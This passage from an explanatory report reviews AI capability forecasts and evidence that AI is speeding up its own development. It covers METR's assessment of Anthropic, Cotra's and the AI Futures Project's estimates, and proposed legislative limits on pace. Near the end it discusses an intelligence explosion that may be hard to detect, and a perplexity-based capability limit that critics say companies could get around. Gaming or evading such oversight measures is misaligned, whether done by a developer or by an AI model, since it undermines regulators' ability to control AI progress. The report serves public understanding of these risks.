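A harder problem is that equal increases in the time a task takes people do not always make it equally harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so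 some of the rapid growth in time horizons over those two years came from how the scale measures difficulty. All the growth since then has been above that range, so the scale does not explain it.

### A forecast worked through

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, published that February, put the 80% horizon at about 30 minutes and forecast that it would reach several hours by 2027. Reaching three hours would take 2.6 doublings, or 18 months at seven months per doubling, which gives August 2027. But a model reached three hours in April 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The model was presumably Mythos Preview, which METR added to its published results on 8 May.

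Much of the gap between two months and 18 comes from the choice of starting date. The 30-minute figure described models from 2025. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August of that year, and reaching three hours eight months later took 2.8 doublings, or about 85 days each. That is close to the 89-day doubling time METR had already measured for models since 2024. The revised test also gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon 55% longer than the old one did. If its 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, the doubling time was about 110 days. Either way, progress was roughly twice as fast as the seven-month rate implied, and the faster trend was visible in the data before the edition came out.

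### How the forecasts fared

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with events in October 2026. Many came from LEAP, a panel that regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) about AI. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. The table also includes a survey of over 1,000 researchers by the research group AI Impacts, and *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years.

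| Who forecast, and when | Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | When will AI solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem? | Around 2054 (median) | Apparently in September 2026 |
| Todd, for LEAP, 2025 | Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, for LEAP, 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
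| Most LEAP forecasters | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Most LEAP forecasters | Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

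Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist missed by more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

The forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. Progress on unsolved problems was almost as fast. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, the researchers' median forecast was wrong by almost three decades. By October AI had solved hundreds of other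 important open problems.

Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between problems with known answers and problems that need new insight. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

Surveys of researchers had already suggested that such long-range medians were fragile. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, even though the two questions describe nearly the same outcome. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the median answer to the same question a year before.

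Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts, especially the earlier ones, were too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and his forecasts were often halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also misread low scores. On the kind of S-shaped curve that underlies the ECI, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects it to gain another two points next will predict far too low a score.

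*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, although many readers thought it extreme. Its own authors judge that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The forecast looked less accurate in August 2025. The scenario's curve showed an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of the year, and commenters replying to tdo took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against it. They were right that the scenario's date was too early, but the delay turned out to be months. The scenario underestimated revenue, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that AI's contribution to AI research is several months ahead of the scenario.

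### The disputed "rapid progress" question

LEAP's best-known result is a forecast about 2030, so nobody can score it yet. In its first survey, in 2025, panellists read three descriptions of the world in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The experts' figure for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reported as the chance of that scenario.

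Critics objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will land between moderate and rapid, and that 23% of panellists will call it rapid. The forecaster answers 23% but sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The expected share and the probability are sure to match only if the panel votes unanimously. This objection seems correct, and it means that the 23% is not evidence of how likely experts thought rapid progress was. Critics also pointed out that even the slow scenario described fairly capable AI, so people who expected a stall had no suitable answer.

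### What the forecasters got right

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate the pace, expecting things in six months that took six to 18, but they erred by less than most other groups, which underestimated it. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

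Todd's comparison is also likely to exaggerate how badly forecasters did. He scored questions about the end of 2026 in October, when a milestone's early arrival could already have shown a forecast to be too slow, but no forecast could yet have been shown to be too fast. The questions are also not independent. The unexpected persistence of the faster trend raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened time horizons and brought in revenue, so several misses may amount to one. And most of the questions concern things that are easy to count, which is where AI has been improving fastest.

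Models have done less well on work without a checkable answer. In one task in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In July, Bogaart and colleagues reported that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game, an ability that matters in any job that takes months to master.

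Epoch AI ran perhaps the most direct comparison, giving six models real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One research organisation's work is a small and unusual sample, and a model that falls short of that standard can still be very useful to an employee. But the result helps explain how forecasters could be so wrong about mathematics and still be right about jobs. A proof is finished once it has been verified, whereas most employers need someone who can also decide what is worth doing and notice when it has gone wrong.

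## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Building an AI model involves a lot of work that a computer can check, such as writing code and running experiments that produce a score. AI has improved fastest at this kind of work, and AI companies now use their own models to help develop the next ones. If this help produces better models sooner, and those models speed up development further, progress will keep accelerating. This feedback loop, which the OECD's fastest scenario assumes, is the main reason to expect "extremely rapid" rather than "rapid" progress.

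### How the loop works

A company gives its newest model to its researchers, who use it to write code, set up experiments and analyse results. They find better training methods sooner and use them to train the next model. That model is better at research, so the researchers give it more of the work, and the cycle repeats.

The cycles may not get shorter, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose each new model makes research *f* times faster, while the next improvement of the same size takes *h* times as much work. Each cycle then lasts *h*/*f* times as long as the one before. If *f* is 2, *h* is 1.5 and the first cycle takes 12 months, the next three take about 9, 7 and 5 months. If *h* is also 2, every cycle takes 12 months, so progress does not speed up even though AI does more and more of the research. Extremely rapid progress requires *f* to stay above *h*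 for several cycles in a row.

Work that AI does not speed up keeps *f* low. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If a ten-day project includes five days of coding and AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes 7.5 days, a speedup of only 1.33x. Even if coding took no time, the other five days would remain, so the speedup would be 2x. A tenfold speedup is possible only if AI speeds up at least 90% of the work.

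Experiments make up a large part of the remaining work. Researchers test most ideas by training models, and an AI that writes code faster does not give them more chips to train on. If an experiment has to run for three weeks, setting it up faster does not shorten the run.

Faster researchers can partly make up for scarce compute by choosing their experiments more carefully. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Researchers who work ten times faster with the same compute then make progress about 3.5 times faster. In this model, speeding up researchers has diminishing returns but no limit on the overall speedup, whereas the coding example has a limit of 2x. Forecasts of the loop depend heavily on which of the two is more accurate.

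### What was known before METR's assessment

The 2025 report had little evidence on this question. Few researchers had studied the overall effect of AI on the pace of AI development. In a 2024 comparison, AI agents beat human engineers on AI research tasks when both had two hours, but lost when both had eight. The eight-hour result was more relevant because real research projects last weeks or months.

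The 2026 edition added a forecast from a pilot study, probably METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would compress six years of progress into two, while superforecasters gave it 8%.

AI companies have since published their own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. A share of code is a poor measure of research, because the code may be routine and people may still make all the important decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a better measure. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's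 own models.

People's reports of their own productivity are also hard to interpret. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working 3 times faster with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Part of the gap is probably because people used AI to do extra work that was not worth the time before. METR suspected that even the lower figures were too high. That month METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

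### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

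The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

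The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

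Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, but the later unreleased models do not fit that account. However, Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

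METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

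Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". So the acceleration that METR measured came mostly from people working with AI.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the redactions removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge the 80% figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the redactions make that finding hard to assess too. Even the hidden evidence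 may not be decisive, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR's estimate is close to Anthropic's own private estimate. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the gain from AI as considerable but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators in it implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

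### Google DeepMind's different account

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

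A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The two statements can both be true, because if improvements are getting harder to find, AI may contribute a great deal and still only keep progress on its old trend, as in the case where *f* equals *h*. Google's position may also have changed during those weeks, or Anthropic may have made better use of AI in its research.

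### What a doubling would imply

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. At the 2025 report's rates, compute grows 4-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, for a combined factor of 12. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, a factor of 144. If compute still grows 4-fold, methods have to improve 36-fold in a year instead of 3-fold. That is about 3.3 times as fast, because 3.3 years of 3-fold improvement multiply to roughly 36. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which she widens to 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

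Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so labour must speed up by the square of the gain in methods, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 times because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times.

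The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's result is sensitive to its starting point. At the 2025 growth rates, a twofold acceleration due entirely to AI implies that researchers work about 11 times faster, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If the acceleration is 1.4-fold and AI causes 80% of it, the same calculation gives only about 3. The argument also treats a doubling in index points per year as a doubling in the combined growth of compute and efficiency, although the index measures the distance between models only roughly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written before METR's assessment, estimated that doubling overall progress would take a labour speed-up of about 5, and called even 4 very unlikely at the time.

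Cotra also thinks Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. METR's figures do not clearly support Cotra's claim. If AI causes only 80% of a doubling, AI alone speeds up progress by less than 2x.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put that contribution at 1.7x. They judge this acceleration to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario written by their group, the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4% in even their most aggressive model. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather have its AI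 and no human researchers than the best human team in the world and no AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35–65%.

| Method used by Lifland and colleagues | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
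| Extend the growth in research speed gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend self-reported speed-ups exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that show a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these methods extrapolate from the same year of fast progress, much of it measured at one company, so they are not independent. The February date is the least convincing. A 1.7x speed-up was very unlikely under the full model, so the remaining runs have unusual settings. If the model failed for a reason other than its settings, selecting those runs does not fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason and reached no strong conclusion.

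Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's estimate does not show compounding, because it only compares the average rate since October 2025 with an earlier one. A pace that doubled once and then held steady would produce the same result. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that an "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

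Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. When researchers get faster, a company has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that compute also adds to progress. In his model, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it only 1.46x, which is less than half of the extra speed. He therefore puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but this doesn't address his objection about compute for experiments. However, if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is still an indirect cause. This matters most for forecasting, because a feedback loop that needs more and more chips will slow down when chips run short.

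### Deliberate limits on pace

Companies and governments could also slow this feedback loop. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, let governments block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

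The waiting period would directly slow the loop. If a cycle takes six months, a 90-day wait would lengthen it by up to half, which could reduce a doubled pace to 1.33 times the original. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. The plan also needs political support, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

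OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which researchers calculate directly from a model's loss. Kaplan objected that this would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Loss does not reflect that later stage of training, so a company could stay within the limit while its models kept improving at AI research.
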